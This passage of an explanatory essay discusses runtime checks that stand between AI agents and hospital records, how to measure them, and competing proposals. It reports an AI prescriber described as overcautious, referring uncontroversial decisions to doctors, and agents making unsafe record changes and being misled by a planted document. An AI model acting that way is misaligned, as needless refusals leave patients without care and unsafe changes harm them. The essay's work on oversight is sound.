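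The hospital also has to measure whether patients get what they need, since a check that refused every order would catch all 60 errors. Zhan and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. In one set of tasks, their safeguard reduced one model's unsafe changes to the record from 12 in 435 attempts to none, but the model completed only 297 of 732 tasks, down from 481. With another model and other tasks, the overall success rate rose while unsafe changes increased from 172 to 307 in 504 attempts. A hospital that tracked only one of these measures could mistake either result for a clear improvement.

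Seeded errors can include only mistakes that someone has thought of. To find others, a clinician should review a sample of the orders the check released against the full chart.

A clinician should also judge whether a sample of the check's blocks were justified. In the radiology test, 191 of 595 blocks (32 percent) were justified when both rules and a second AI checked the agents. A low share can reflect a good agent, which makes fewer real errors for the check to find. With rules alone, 4 of 35 blocks were justified for the agent that made the fewest severe errors, compared with 11 of 15 for one of the weaker agents. Because the share is likely to fall as agents improve, the hospital should compare it only between periods with the same agent.

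Overrides are most useful when the hospital sorts them by cause. If most are due to "no recent result on file", the connection to the laboratory may need repair. If clinicians keep overriding a rule because they disagree with it, the rule may be wrong.

Finally, the hospital should measure the harm from waiting. The average time to settle a refusal can be short even when a few patients wait for days, so the slowest cases matter most. The hospital should also count patients who ran out of tablets, got a dose late or passed the deadline for a scan. In Strom's trial, none of the 194 blocked orders analyzed led to harm, but by the rule of three, that result is still compatible with harm in about 1.5 percent of blocks.

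### How published proposals compare

Several proposals would also put a check between the agent and the record. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an AI needs three digitally signed confirmations before it can prescribe a controlled drug, from the patient's record, a drug-interaction service and a licence register. Each confirmation applies to a single request, and the published example also has an expiry time. The agent therefore can't invent an interaction check or reuse an old one. But a signature proves only where the information came from, so the information could still be wrong.

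*ClinGuard* is closer to the designs above. It checks each change to the record against fixed rules before the change happens, and logs the decision. Its developers built it on stored hospital data, have not used it in live care, and do not claim that it makes patients safer.

Writing enough rules is a problem for all such systems. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) presents a safety policy of 88 rules for agents that use medical records, but turns only 23 of them into working code. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes software that converts more of the 88 automatically. Even converting all of them would show only that the software enforces the policy. Someone would still have to test whether the rules, which an AI model drafted, prevent the errors that harm patients.

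Other proposals rely more on people or on the AI itself. Dinc and Ardic recommend clinical approval for high-impact decisions, along with monitoring of overrides and unusual patterns of action. In the designs above, a nurse takes part in every insulin change, but most levothyroxine renewals go through without anyone reviewing them. In *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, Mesko (2026) wants the AI to recognise when it needs human help. That ability would be valuable, but it is a poor safeguard to depend on, since the agents in the radiology test often cited the misleading document as evidence.

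The National Academy of Medicine has published five draft conditions for safe care in the age of AI. They apply to the whole health system and do not specify a check on individual acts. One condition calls for automated, standardised measurement of safety. Hospitals could meet part of it by publishing how many seeded errors their checks catch.

Utah requires monthly reports from Doctronic on approvals, refusals, complaints and how often doctors agree with the AI. The reports do not have to include results from a test with deliberately planted errors, which would show whether the doctors notice when the AI is wrong.

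### Delay, and the case for earlier prevention

One objection is that checks delay care, and patients can be harmed by going without it. Utah's AI office gave this reason for not requiring a full health record for every renewal. Its head, Zach Boyd, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Doctronic's AI has been too cautious and often refers uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

The objection is strong against any check that simply stops treatment, but weaker against the levothyroxine design, because the patient gets her tablets and the main burden is a blood test. Even that burden needs to be justified. *Is annual surveillance of all treated hypothyroid patients necessary?* questions whether everyone needs a yearly test, although it also cites studies in which only about 60 percent of treated patients had normal TSH levels. If longer intervals prove safe for stable patients, the hospital should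 relax the rule.

Insulin is harder because it has no equivalent of a 30-day supply. If an insulin order is refused and staff take an hour to respond, the delay could do more harm than the error the refusal prevented. A ward that can't respond within minutes should not let an agent change insulin doses.

The other objection is that preventing errors earlier may do more good than catching them at the end. The radiology test supports this. With only basic access controls, the best agent made a severe error in 7.3 percent of attempts and the worst in 27.1 percent, a gap of about 20 percentage points. The two checks together reduced errors by about 6 points on average, so choosing a better agent would have helped more than adding both checks to a poor one. The exact gap is uncertain, partly because the researchers used a model from the same family as the best agent to draft ideas for the cases.

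Earlier prevention would help in all three examples. The clinic could order the thyroid test in the eleventh month, so the result is ready before the renewal. The glucose meter could require a scanned wristband before taking a reading, and the surgeon could enter the latest date for the scan in a form that software can read. A hospital should do these things first, because each one leaves fewer refusals for staff to handle. The final check would still be necessary, because the best agent made severe errors in 1 attempt in 14, and a nurse can change the pump after the agent has read the chart.
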